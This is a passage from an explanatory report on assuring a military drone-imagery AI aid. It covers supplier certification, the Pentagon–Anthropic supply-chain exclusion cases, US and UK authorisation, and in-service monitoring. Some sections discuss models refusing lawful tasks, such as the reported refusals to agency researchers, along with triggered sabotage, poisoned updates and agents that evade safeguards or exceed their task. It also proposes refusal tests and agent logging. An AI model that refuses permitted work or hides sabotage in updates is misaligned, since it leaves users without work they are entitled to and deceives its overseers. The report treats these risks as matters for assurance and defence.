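The complaint about unclear document labels is at least as strong. MeriTalk reports that witnesses at the November hearing described companies securing entire packages of data because officials had not marked which part was sensitive. Allison Giddens, co-owner of a precision manufacturer, warned that specialised subcontractors, such as those that heat-treat metal, might drop out. If they all did, the buyer would have nobody to make the part, however secure its remaining suppliers were.

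Harper (2026), in *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*, quotes the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, as saying that over half of more than 1,100 responses supported the pause and some reform. This does not show that half of all contractors agree. Companies unhappy with a rule are more likely to write in, and Hive Systems puts the number of responses in internal summaries at 997, of which only 509 came from the defence industry. Davies also argues that certification checks security at one moment while security changes constantly, which is true, but self-assessment has the same limitation.

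Many companies have continued regardless. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports a survey by Redspin, which sells CMMC assessments. In the survey, 78.2% of respondents were still working towards level 2 certification or already had it, and 21.9% had delayed or slowed their efforts. The published percentages are consistent with as few as 64 responses. In that case, the 75% who saw value in certification would be 48 companies, and the percentages for the three reasons they gave would correspond to 33, 30 and 28 of those 48. With 64 responses, the Wilson interval for the share that had delayed or slowed their efforts runs from about 14% to 33%, even if the respondents were typical.

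Large contractors may keep the requirement in place on their own. In the same survey, only 23.3% of prime contractors, the companies that deal directly with the Pentagon, were relaxing the second-phase requirements for their subcontractors. Another 39.5% had not decided.

In the drone aid's register, the expected loss from a stolen password is $0.81 million a year. That figure is invented, but it allows a rough test of whether an outside assessment would be worth its price. A certificate lasts three years, so the Pentagon's highest estimate for an assessment comes to about $39,000 a year, and the assessment would pay for itself if it reduced the loss by 5%. If the assessment were priced at just under $200,000 in total, it would have to reduce the loss by about 8%, and at $600,000 by about 25%. The lower two targets look achievable for a company that holds the model, but none of the three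 would make sense for a company that makes the drone's carrying case.

Requirements should therefore follow the ranking by criticality, with outside checks for the few suppliers that can alter or copy the model, and self-assessment for most others. The labelling firm is an awkward case because it is both small and critical. Two witnesses at the November hearing proposed secure online environments in which small suppliers could work with sensitive information without building their own systems. This suits labelling because labellers can draw boxes on aerial photographs on screen. The supplier could show labellers one image at a time and block downloads, which would protect the footage at modest cost. These restrictions would not stop a labeller from marking a truck as background, so the supplier would still need the comparison between the two firms' labels.

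## Depending on a supplier, and excluding one

A unit can lose the drone aid even if every component passes its checks. A commercial developer can change a model, restrict how customers use it, or withdraw it. A government can order its armed forces to remove a supplier's products. Nobody tampers with a file in any of these cases, so hashes, scanners and bills of materials give no warning.

### Estimating the dependence

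The assessor needs to know who controls updates, how many systems use the model, how long a replacement would take, and how much worse the unit would perform in the meantime. Control of updates comes first because it determines how suddenly the unit would lose the model. The unit's image-recognition model is a file on the drone. Suppose the report-writing model runs on its developer's computers, and the unit reaches it over a network.

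| What happens | Image-recognition model | Report-writing model |
|---|---|---|
| The developer withdraws it | It keeps working but gets no updates | It stops at once |
| The developer changes it | Nothing changes until the unit loads the new version | The reports may change overnight |
| The developer forbids a use | The file still works, but the unit may breach its contract | The developer can also block the account |
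| The government orders it out | The unit must remove it by the deadline | The unit must stop using it by the deadline |

The first row is true only if the file works without contacting the supplier. Some software checks its licence over the internet and stops working when it gets no response. The unit can test this by disconnecting the aid from outside networks for longer than the licence period and flying it as usual.

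Suppose replacing the image-recognition model would take 300 days: 60 to agree a contract, 120 to train the new model, 90 to test it and 30 to install it. If the government gives the unit 180 days to remove the aid, the analyst would work without one for 120 days, or about 131 flights at 400 a year. In the earlier invented example, she finds 90 of every 100 vehicles with the aid and 70 without it. At 20 vehicles a flight, she would miss about 525 vehicles that she would have found with the aid. If she lost the aid immediately, she would work without one for 300 days and miss about 1,315 such vehicles.

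The gap grows if other systems use the same model. Suppose a gate camera and a convoy planner also depend on it, and one team has to test the three replacements in turn. The last system waits an extra 180 days, so its gap after a 180-day order is 300 days instead of 120. Three separate registers would each show 120 days, so somebody has to compare bills of materials across the organisation to find the shared model.

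Assessors have few past cases for estimating how often a supplier drops out. They can more usefully list the events that could cause it, such as a contract renewal, a sale of the company or a dispute over permitted uses, and report the gap for each.

### The legal powers

The Pentagon can always buy from another supplier. Two US statutes also let it exclude a company as a supply chain risk, even from subcontracts. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) explains one statute, and Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* compares it with the other.

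| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defence authorisation act for 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who might do the harm | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or otherwise subvert it | Sabotage a product, add unwanted functions, extract data, or otherwise manipulate it |
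| Who can use the power | The Pentagon, for its national security systems | Executive agencies, for the products the act covers |

Under section 3252, the secretary must consult procurement officials and determine in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. He must also tell congressional committees which measures he considered. Pentagon rules also require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence.

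Section 4713 also requires officials to consider less drastic measures and, normally, to give the company notice and a chance to respond before excluding it. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that the company can challenge the exclusion within 60 days of the notice. The challenge goes to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

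### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026, the Pentagon used both statutes against Anthropic, whose Claude model was already part of its Maven targeting system. The District Court describes the facts in detail, and most are undisputed. The Pentagon had cleared the company for top secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. The terms of use already barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

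That autumn, the Pentagon asked for a clause permitting all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

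The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. On 3 March, he formally excluded Anthropic under both statutes. On 4 March, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the risk assessment, told Anthropic by email that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing a contract. The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered officials to remove the company's products from all systems within 180 days.

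The legal exclusion was narrower than Hegseth's announcement. Government lawyers conceded that no statute allowed him to ban all commercial activity with Anthropic. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* lists the limits they described for the section 3252 designation. The designation applied only to work on which Anthropic was a formal subcontractor. Contractors could still use Claude in work for other customers. Under a general licence, they could even use it to write software for a national security system.

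The Pentagon itself also needed time to stop using Claude. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), citing CNBC, reports that Anthropic's models supported American operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed. By 20 November, Michael was saying that the Pentagon did not use Claude for "war activities".

### Two courts, two answers

On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the District Court in California struck down the section 3252 designation. She ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. She also held that the statute concerns covert acts, so an open disagreement about contract terms does not qualify. She further found that there was no evidence of which less intrusive measures officials had considered.

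Michael had written the risk assessment while negotiating the contract, although Pentagon rules assign such assessments to the under secretary for intelligence. Different people should do the two jobs, because a negotiator who is losing an argument may start to see the other side as a threat.

On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the section 4713 exclusion by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority relied on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency, and that Anthropic had objected, under its terms of use, to a possible operation. The majority held that section 4713 does not require malicious intent, but the dissenting judge thought it does. The majority also treated the Pentagon's failure to follow the required procedures before the exclusion as harmless,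 and concluded that the refused contract term, not Anthropic's public advocacy, caused the exclusion.

The District Court had given the same incidents much less weight. The agency that encountered the refusals, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with it to resolve them. An Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in the operation in a remark to another company, but Anthropic's chief executive told the Pentagon before the exclusion that Anthropic had no objection.

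On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted that the court would probably grant it (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). He points to three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. But those cases cannot show how often such requests succeed without a count of the similar requests that the court refused.

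For now, a permanent injunction blocks the section 3252 designation, but the section 4713 order is in force. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises contractors to treat the order as an active requirement. The Mondaq article adds that contractors need not remove Anthropic's products until a contracting officer directs them to in writing.

### The arguments

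The Pentagon's best argument is that a commander who plans an operation around a model needs to know it will work, because people may die if it refuses a lawful request. Michael says Anthropic told officials that they would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. He also argues that a supplier whose terms rule out weapons development is a risk to a department supplied by weapons developers. Testing each version doesn't fully resolve the concern about reliability, because a restriction the developer has not disclosed might appear only in situations the testers left out.

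Anthropic's best argument is that it neither sought control over operations nor could have exercised it. The District Court found it undisputed that the company cannot access, alter or shut down a copy of Claude on Pentagon systems, and cannot see what users ask it. The limits on use were purely contractual. Anthropic said these limits reflected its knowledge of how its models fail. It also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that the appeals ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive.

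Lawyers outside the case mostly explain the two rulings by the wording of the statutes. One statute applies to an adversary, which has to be hostile, while the other applies to "any person", which can include a friendly company. This gives the government a strong textual argument that does not depend on Michael's account of the negotiations. The *National Law Review* article focuses more on the consequences, since the government could now use a power associated with hostile suppliers against domestic companies whose restrictions get in its way. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out that the government had to win only once to create risks for everyone who relies on the supplier.

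### Sabotage, refusals and limits on use

The case combines three risks that an assessor should record separately. *Sabotage* is when someone at the developer secretly changes the model to harm its user. A *contractual limit* is the buyer's open promise not to use the model in certain ways. A *refusal* is when the model declines a lawful task because of its training, perhaps without anyone having intended it.

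The published evidence of sabotage is thin. The government dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter deployed copies and argued instead that a future update might be poisoned. The District Court replied that many defence software suppliers could hide unwanted functions in an update, and the D.C. Circuit did not find that Anthropic had a hostile motive. But the contractual limits on use are not in doubt, and a commander whose plans require a forbidden use has good reason to worry about them.

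Testers could estimate how often the drone unit's report-writing model refuses requests by giving it 300 varied ones from its real work, including some about strikes and casualties. If it refuses none, the 95% upper bound on the refusal rate for similar requests is about 1%. This test would not reveal contractual limits, which somebody has to find by reading the contract, and it could easily miss sabotage that waits for a trigger.

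Changing supplier may not remove the limits either. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. Yet OpenAI was among eight companies that agreed in May to deploy their AI on classified networks "for lawful operational use", according to Vincent. Only the contracts can show how OpenAI's stated limits fit with that wording.

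### NSPM-11 and the Senate bill

National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which Trump issued on 5 June 2026, addresses what outside parties can do to an AI system, whatever their motives. According to an account on Mondaq, agencies must use contract clauses to ensure that no company or adversary can "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system. They must also test their systems, adapt commercial or open-source AI from many suppliers, and, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy.

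A contract clause is not enough on its own, because the developer of the report-writing model could promise never to switch it off and still be able to do so. Moving the model to government-controlled computers would remove that ability. The supplier of the image-recognition file already cannot switch it off if the file needs no licence check, and the unit can prevent unwanted changes by installing only updates it has approved.

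The memorandum directs agencies, so it will mainly affect suppliers through their contracts. It gave the Pentagon and intelligence agencies 120 days, until 3 October, to update procurement, write a joint strategy for AI risk and standardise their test methods. Some of this work may be classified, so the lack of a public document would not prove they missed the deadline. The assessor should ask the contracting officer which clauses now apply.

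The Senate bill of October 2026 would add reporting duties for the largest AI contractors, in addition to the 72-hour reports of serious incidents. According to Vincent, they would have to tell the Pentagon who has access to model weights and training, and describe past cases in which models evaded safeguards or took autonomous actions unprompted. They would have to certify at least every 90 days that this information was still accurate, and report vulnerabilities and worrying behaviour within seven days of finding them to be material.

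This would help an assessor look for insiders and for agents that exceed their instructions. But the duties Vincent lists do not include warning the Pentagon before withdrawing or restricting a model, so the bill would do little about dependence on suppliers. The bill was still a proposal when she reported on it on 8 October. If it becomes law, the Pentagon would have 180 days to write the regulations.

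### Remedies and their risks

| Remedy | What it helps with | New risks |
|---|---|---|
| Several suppliers | One company leaves, or the government excludes it | More firms to check, and perhaps a shared weakness |
| Government-hosted copy | Overnight shut-off and unannounced changes | The government must guard and maintain the copy, which goes out of date |
| Escrow | The supplier goes bankrupt or stops support | A deposit that nobody can use, and another copy to steal |
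| Open-weight model | Nobody can take back the downloaded file | The enemy can study the same file, and no supplier has to repair it |

For the drone aid, a second supplier with a tested model could cut replacement time from 300 days to 30. That would close the gap after a 180-day order and reduce the number of extra vehicles missed after an overnight loss from about 1,315 to about 130. The unit would have to test both models after every update. If each supplier has a 10% chance of dropping out in a given year, the chance of losing both is 1% when the causes are independent, but could be as high as 10% when both rely on the same cloud company or base model.

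Hosting its own copy of a system does not make a buyer independent of the supplier. Poland signed a deal for Maven in November 2026, worth about $300 million over five years, and its defence minister said that the servers and data would stay with the Polish armed forces. Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk* objects that this leaves open who writes and updates the software, and what Poland would do if it wanted to leave early.

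In *escrow*, the supplier deposits with a third party what the buyer would need to continue without the supplier, and the third party releases it under agreed conditions. For the drone aid, the deposit should include the training footage, labels, code and instructions as well as the finished model. The buyer should pay another firm to do one test rebuild of the model from the deposit, because a missing file is much easier to obtain while the supplier is still in business. The contract should also define the release conditions precisely, because the two sides may otherwise argue about them during an emergency.

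An open-weight model gives the unit the most freedom, but the enemy can use the same weights to design patterns to paint on trucks. The unit also needs engineers who can maintain the model.

Neither hosting nor escrow would have kept Claude in use after the government's order, because the order applied to Anthropic's products wherever they ran. A unit that fears its supplier will be excluded therefore needs a replacement from another supplier or a way to work without the model. A way to work without the model may be enough for report writing, because the analyst can write her own reports if she still does so often enough to stay quick at it.

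## Authorising use and monitoring the system in service

In the United States, an authorising official decides whether the unit may use the drone aid. The official may never have seen the drone fly, and decides from a package of documents that includes the security plan, the assessor's findings and a list of unfixed weaknesses. In Britain, the decision may stay within the Army or go as high as a minister, depending on how the team rates the risk. In both countries, the evidence starts to go out of date as soon as the approval is signed, so the approval should also specify who will monitor the system and what would make them withdraw it.

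### The American route

The Pentagon's standard procedure for authorising computer systems is the Risk Management Framework. For AI, the Pentagon uses it together with a shorter process, Assess Only, which suits components that do not need their own authorisation. In the drone aid, the image-recognition model would go through Assess Only. Data scientists would hand over its test results, the cyber team would check the model file and the computers that produced it, and a security assessor would record any remaining problems. The onboard computer and the ground station, which host the model, would go through the full framework and receive the authorisation to operate.

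The model's team can count some of the host system's controls towards the model's own security requirements, which DoD calls inheritance. If the ground station encrypts its disks and makes staff sign in with a physical key, the team need not build those protections again. But these controls protect the model only on that host. If somebody copies the model to a spare laptop to keep the unit working during a repair, the copy no longer has the ground station's encryption or sign-in check, but the model's paperwork still looks complete.

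Tailoring the controls to the mission gives nobody the freedom to accept unmanageable risks or skip steps, DoD warns. Risks that the changes leave open go into a Plan of Action and Milestones, where the team must track and close them. For the drone aid, part of the plan might look like this:

| Weakness | Repair | Owner | Due | Until then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The maintenance laptop accepts unsigned model files | Reject any file without a valid signature | Developer | 60 days | Two people attend every update |
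| A service account has had the same password for three years | Replace the password with keys that expire daily | Supplier's security manager | 30 days | The account cannot open the folder of finished models |
| The analyst caught only two of 14 painted trucks in the trials | A second person watches samples of unmarked video | Unit commander | 90 days | Commanders treat a "clear road" report as unconfirmed |

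The official should read the last column first, because it describes the system he is about to authorise, before any repair due in 90 days has been made.

He can then refuse, permit the system for testing only, authorise it with conditions, or authorise it in full, usually for up to three years. Given that table, authorising the aid with conditions looks like the sensible choice. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) offers a way to write them. It borrows the term "operational design domain" from self-driving cars, meaning the conditions for which engineers designed and assessed a system, and compares it with aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements. The aid's domain might be daylight, contrast above a set value, a height of 50 to 80 metres, and use only for reporting to patrols. The limit on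 use is the condition most likely to be broken, since no software enforces it.

The authorising official accepts only the cyber risk. Under *MIL-STD-882E*, the safety standard with the four severity categories, acquisition managers accept the risk of accidents, and more serious risks need a more senior manager. A programme that applies both procedures therefore has someone to accept the risk of missing vehicles in haze. But the two signatories may never discuss the risks they accept, and each could reasonably assume that the other has dealt with the risk that the analyst stops watching the unmarked video.

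### Faster authorisation, and weapons that choose targets

In September 2025, about ten weeks after DoD finished the current version of its AI guide, the Pentagon's chief information officer announced the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct as a replacement for the framework. Its five phases are design, building, testing, onboarding and operations. Officials had complained that the old framework relied on static checklists and manual work. They want automated checks and continuous monitoring, so that they can see changes in a system as they happen instead of waiting for the next review.

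This would help with the supplier's servers, where software can report an unpatched library within minutes, but less with a drone that is out of contact for hours. An automated scan of the ground station also cannot reveal that trucks now have painted roofs. The AI guide still describes the older framework throughout, so a project team should ask its authorising official which of the two frameworks they expect the evidence to follow.

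Weapons that choose their own targets need a further review. DoD tells users of its guide to read it alongside Directive 3000.09, which covers weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The latest revision that can be dated with confidence is from January 2023, and readers who rely on the details should check for a later one. The 2023 text requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which is looser than requiring a person to approve each shot. Senior officials must review most such weapons before development and again before fielding. Developers must also retest a weapon if its behaviour changes, for example through machine learning.

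The drone aid falls outside the directive because it draws boxes and a person decides what they mean. If an engineer connected its output to a weapon that fired without anyone choosing the target, the same model would become part of an autonomous weapon. This is another reason to state the permitted use in the authorisation.

### The British route

Under its directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, MOD requires an ethical risk assessment at the start of a project and again whenever a material change in scope or output may alter the risk. "Ethical" is broader here than it sounds, since the principles behind the assessment include reliability and security. The team's rating of the residual risk then determines who must approve:

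| Rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The ministry's second permanent secretary, one of its most senior civil servants, or exceptionally a minister |
| Major | A defence-wide body, such as the Investments Approvals Committee |
| Moderate or minor | The organisation concerned, such as the Army, which may delegate the decision |

Even a cheap project can go to ministers, because cost does not determine the level of approval. MOD also gives special attention to AI used for kinetic effects (physical force, such as a strike) and to novel or contentious applications.

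The rating depends heavily on what the team believes about its controls. Suppose the team rated the risk from the painted trucks as moderate because it expected the analyst to catch half of them. If she catches only two out of 14 in a trial, that control is not working as intended. If the new rating is major, the defence-wide body makes the decision instead of the Army. A team that wants a quick answer therefore has a reason to postpone such a trial, so whoever approves a moderate rating should ask which controls it relies on and when somebody last tested them.

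The directive's wording also leaves gaps. Project leaders must inform the Responsible AI Senior Officer about "medium or high risk" projects, but the five ratings in the table include neither word. A less careful team might not treat "moderate" as "medium". The directive also exempts common office tools when the material they produce poses a low risk. Someone could describe the unit's report-writing model as an office tool, but the exemption should not apply because patrols act on its reports.

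The Responsible AI Senior Officer's part in the decision is less clear than it appears in the table. When AI passes from one organisation to another, for example from a laboratory to the Army, MOD requires the receiving officer to "understand and accept the risk of using the product". But MOD's 2025 report states that these officers are not responsible for system-level assurance or operational deployment. Both statements can be true if the officer relies on evidence from others, but the officer then accepts a risk without having a duty to examine it, and needs at least the authority to send back weak evidence.

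Each organisation's board must send the second permanent secretary an annual statement of AI ethical assurance, backed by evidence that an auditor could check. The firmest rule in MOD's directive is that if a system in operation behaves outside acceptable bounds, the organisation must take it out of use until someone at the appropriate level has reviewed it. More generally, work must halt "in a safe manner" where severe harm is occurring or significant harm is imminent. For the aid, a safe halt means that the analyst can carry on by eye, which requires her to have kept that skill.

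AI from outside the ministry must give the same level of assurance as AI that the ministry develops itself, as defence minister Luke Pollard confirmed in an answer to Parliament on 17 October 2025 (reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Defence*, 2025). This is fair in principle but awkward for the drone aid, because its supplier cannot say which images were used to train the open-weight model it started from.

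### British practice so far

MOD describes its implementation of responsible AI as "at a formative stage" in *Laying the Groundwork*, its 2025 report on the senior officers. Over half of the 17 organisations had introduced ethics guidance and training, so up to eight had not. The officers reported skills shortages and gaps in data management, and some relied on technical experts who helped alongside their main jobs. They also expected more AI systems to move from research teams into operational units, at which point the receiving officer has to accept the risk.

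The same report finds that governance matches the level of AI activity. This is its most reassuring finding but also the hardest to verify, because it summarises what the organisations wrote about themselves. An organisation unaware of some of its AI systems would leave them out of the comparison and could honestly report that its governance was a match.

*AI Assurance in UK Defence*, a June 2026 study by Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow, reviews the directive's requirements one by one. According to PulseAugur's summary, *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*, the study identifies eight areas of difficulty, including the adequacy of evidence and argument, human-AI interaction and ethical considerations. Cockburn and Farrow conclude that the directive offers a foundation, but that applying it will take better methods, more guidance and more capable organisations. A close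 reading of the text can show where a team would struggle to comply, but somebody would have to follow real projects to find out how many teams have struggled.

The ministry had already conceded much of this. In its cover note of November 2024, it told teams that where they could not yet meet a requirement, they should understand the risk and plan a route to compliance. It also promised a second part with practical guidance. *Supporting Resources*, a page on a British military ethics website, now lists an ethical risk assessment toolkit as Part 2. Neither the note nor the toolkit answers Cockburn and Farrow's complaint about evidence, which would still apply even if the toolkit were good. Teams can use a form to record whether the evidence is adequate, but somebody still has to know what evidence would be adequate for a model that fails in haze.

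*AI ethics in defence faces a paradox* (OII, 2026) suggests why such problems persist. It reports that researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute analysed more than 1,000 publications and found seven barriers to governing defence AI ethically. The researchers attribute the difficulty more to how the barriers interact than to any single barrier. The drone unit could easily face such an interaction. If the rules require "appropriate" assurance and the unit has no specialist, nobody there can tell whether it has complied.

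### Acceptable risk in a system built to cause harm

All these procedures need a level of risk at which someone will give approval. Civilian safety engineers define safety as freedom from intolerable risk, and count any injury or damage as harm. Applied strictly to an air defence missile, this definition gives an absurd result, because it treats destroying the incoming target as a harm that engineers should reduce.

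In *Managing Inherent Risk*, Braun, Brettin and colleagues (2026) separate three kinds of risk. The first is unintended harm, such as debris falling on a house, which engineers should reduce as they would in a car. The second is intended harm, the destruction of the target, which military decisions and the law of armed conflict govern. The third is the harm the attacker would do if nobody stopped him. To judge whether a system is worth its risks, the paper compares deploying it with not deploying it.

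The drone aid is not a weapon, but suppose commanders started to direct artillery using the analyst's reports. The comparison might look like this, with invented figures for people killed or wounded in a year:

| | Without the aid | With the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Civilians, in mistaken strikes | 1 | 3 |
| Soldiers on patrol, in enemy attacks | 12 | 7 |
| Total | 13 | 10 |

Enemy fighters whom the artillery hits on purpose are not in the table, since hitting them is the aim. Braun and colleagues also exclude cyber attacks from the external threat, because an air defence system is not meant to counter them. An assessor must still count the results of such attacks somewhere. An ambush that succeeds because a painted truck fooled the aid belongs with the soldiers' casualties in the table's right-hand column.

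The casualty figures for soldiers are the least reliable, because they depend on what the enemy will do. Braun and colleagues accept that such risks are extremely hard to calculate. The aid adds two civilian casualties, so it lowers the total only if it prevents more than two among the soldiers. This break-even figure helps because a commander who doubts the figures of 12 and seven may still be confident that the aid will prevent more than two.

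The total also does not show who bears the harm. Five fewer soldiers are hurt, but two more civilians are. Braun and colleagues cite a warning about "risk subsidy", in which a good overall balance conceals unacceptable behaviour under particular conditions. They argue that their own balance avoids this problem because it compares benefit and collateral damage within one scenario. That is not enough in this example, because the soldiers and civilians are in the same scenario and the harm still moves from one group to the other.

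An official should therefore set a limit for each group and also compare the totals. Before making these calculations, the official should treat the legal protection of civilians as fixed.

The limits also depend on circumstances. An accidental missile launch that hits a house would be barely tolerable in peacetime, as Braun and colleagues point out, but people under attack might judge the same system very differently. Since development can take decades, engineers may be designing for a security situation that no longer exists when the system enters service. The approval should state the security situation it is based on and lapse when that situation changes. Braun and colleagues propose no numerical limit and list acceptance criteria for defence systems as a subject that still needs research.

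### Thresholds and speed

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that AI companies and "AI safety" organisations have been able to set their own limits because none were agreed. They say these groups have taken over terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" and weakened their meaning, so that a system can appear to have passed the kind of scrutiny engineers apply to a reactor when it has not. Khlaaf and Myers West blame the idea of an arms race with China for making this acceptable, and warn that insecure AI in military systems would give adversaries an advantage.

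Khlaaf and Myers West follow Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found risk analysis during the Cold War. Starr held that experts in a democracy should measure risks and leave accountable decision-makers to decide how much risk is tolerable. For nuclear power, he recommended an upper limit of about one death a year per 10,000 people, with a design target far below it. The passage that Khlaaf and Myers West quote states that target in two ways that differ by a factor of ten, so anyone adopting it would first need to find out which he meant.

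The figure does not suit the drone unit in any case. For 200 soldiers on patrol, Starr's upper limit allows one death in 50 years, which would rule out wartime patrols with or without the aid. His practice of stating a limit openly and having someone accountable choose it would suit the unit much better.

Officials reply that caution can also do harm. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 treats moving too slowly as a greater danger than imperfectly aligned AI, and calls for the newest models to reach the armed forces within 30 days of public release. Britain's MOD takes a milder position, warning that without proper assurance it may use systems too soon, while they are unsafe, or too late, and miss valuable opportunities. Kapusta and colleagues also want the Pentagon to field AI faster than it has before, though they expect clear and consistent requirements to account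 for most of the increase in speed.

The two sides disagree most directly about using human performance as a benchmark. MOD allows teams to aim for results at least as good overall as those of an existing method, including human judgement. Khlaaf and Myers West reject human performance as a measure of acceptable risk because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. They have a point about averages, because an enemy can exploit the same blind spot in the aid on every drone in the fleet, while analysts do not all share the same blind spot. But rejecting the aid means relying on the analyst alone, and nobody can judge that choice without knowing how many vehicles she misses.

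The harm from delay can be estimated. In the invented figures used earlier, the analyst finds 70 of every 100 vehicles alone and 90 with the aid. Over a six-month delay, with 200 flights and 20 vehicles a flight, she would miss about 800 vehicles she could have found with it. If she watches only the boxes, she finds 75 of every 100, and the delay would make her miss about 200. In haze, delay does no harm, because she does better without the aid. So the officials' argument depends on how people use the system, and finding that out takes some of the time they want to save.

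Authorising a system quickly leaves less evidence of its reliability, and that loss is just as easy to calculate. Hegseth's 30 days apply to new commercial models, but the calculation is clearest for the drone. The unit makes about 33 flights in 30 days. If none of them has a silent crash, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is still about 9%, compared with 1% after 300 flights without one.

Real cases only partly support either side. The rushed target reviews before the Minab strike, and the cuts to the team for reducing civilian harm, fit the warning about weakened safeguards, but the wrong label was years old and no published account shows that anyone formally lowered a risk threshold for the software. Evidence for the other side is also limited, because officials seldom publish estimates of the harm that a particular delay caused. Imperial College London argues in a briefing paper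 that effective assurance allows organisations to adopt AI rapidly, which suggests that the choice between speed and safety arises partly because too few people are available to do the checks.

Khlaaf and Myers West have the better case on who should decide, and the officials are right that the decision should take the consequences of inaction into account. Anyone who asks for a shorter test should have to estimate the vehicle losses or casualties that the delay would cause, and sign that estimate as the assessor signs hers.

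### Watching the system in service

Kapusta and colleagues divide assurance into preparing for it, establishing it and maintaining it, and they want a written plan for maintaining it before the system enters service. For the drone aid, the plan starts with logs. Each flight should record the fingerprint of the model file at start-up, the detection threshold, the time of every processed frame, the boxes with their scores, and any vehicle the analyst added or rejected. An investigator can then tell whether the model missed a truck or crashed, or someone swapped its file. For the report-writing model, the log should show which messages and files it read and every action it tried, including those that the system blocked. This log should sit on a computer that the model cannot change. The drone logs also need protection because they reveal which roads the army watches.

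A drift alarm warns that the aid is getting worse. Suppose the aid normally misses 25 of every 100 vehicles, and each month two people go slowly through recorded video containing 200 vehicles to count its misses. They would expect to find about 50. If the alarm is set to sound at 63 or more, it will sound by chance in about 2% of months when the miss rate hasn't changed. If the miss rate jumps to 35%, the alarm has an 87% chance of sounding in the first month.

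Slow drift is harder to catch. At a miss rate of 28%, the chance of an alarm in any one month is about 15%. The unit should also keep a running total. Over six months and 1,200 vehicles, it would expect 300 misses without drift. An alarm at 331 misses would catch the slow drift about 64% of the time, again with a false alarm rate of about 2%. Software could instead track the average score or the number of boxes per flight, which needs no manual work. But fewer boxes may mean only that there are fewer trucks on the road.

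Access reviews often find problems. Every month, someone compares the list of accounts with the list of people who still need them, and asks a named owner to justify each service account. The review should include the report-writing model's permissions, because people add connections to an agent when they need them and seldom remove them afterwards.

The unit should also keep the last approved model, with its settings and fingerprint, so that it can roll back if necessary. It should practise restoring that model, because an untested rollback may fail. Rolling back works against a bad update, but it does not help if a labeller poisoned the training data for both versions, and it may make matters worse if only the new version was trained on snow.

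Much of this relies on people reporting what they see. MOD has found it useful to have responsible AI officers at working level who can take concerns to the senior officer, and compares them to the people who run safety and mishap programmes in military units. The AI officers can collect reports of near misses as well as accidents. A fall in reports needs checking, because it can mean that the aid has improved or that the analyst has stopped reporting problems.

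### When to reassess

Some changes should reopen the assessment whatever the calendar says:

| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| A new model, camera or image library | Compare old and new versions on the same footage before flying |
| A new use, such as directing artillery | Rate the risk again and return to the approving official |
| A new region or season | Check a sample by hand in the first week |
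| An intrusion at the supplier | Stop updates, check fingerprints and review the stolen-model estimate |
| A drift alarm | Limit the aid to the conditions in which it still works |
| An agent acts outside its task | Remove the permission first, then investigate |

However, software may change every week. *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026), a white paper on software-defined defence, in which armed forces improve equipment by updating its software, points out that a system cannot keep pace with weekly updates if every patch requires full recertification. It recommends tools that produce a new, dated assurance record with each patch, so that certifiers can see what changed and why. Civilian users have validated such tools, but military use would be a further step. For the drone aid, such a record could show that an update changed only the screen labels and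 that the 300 clean flights still count.

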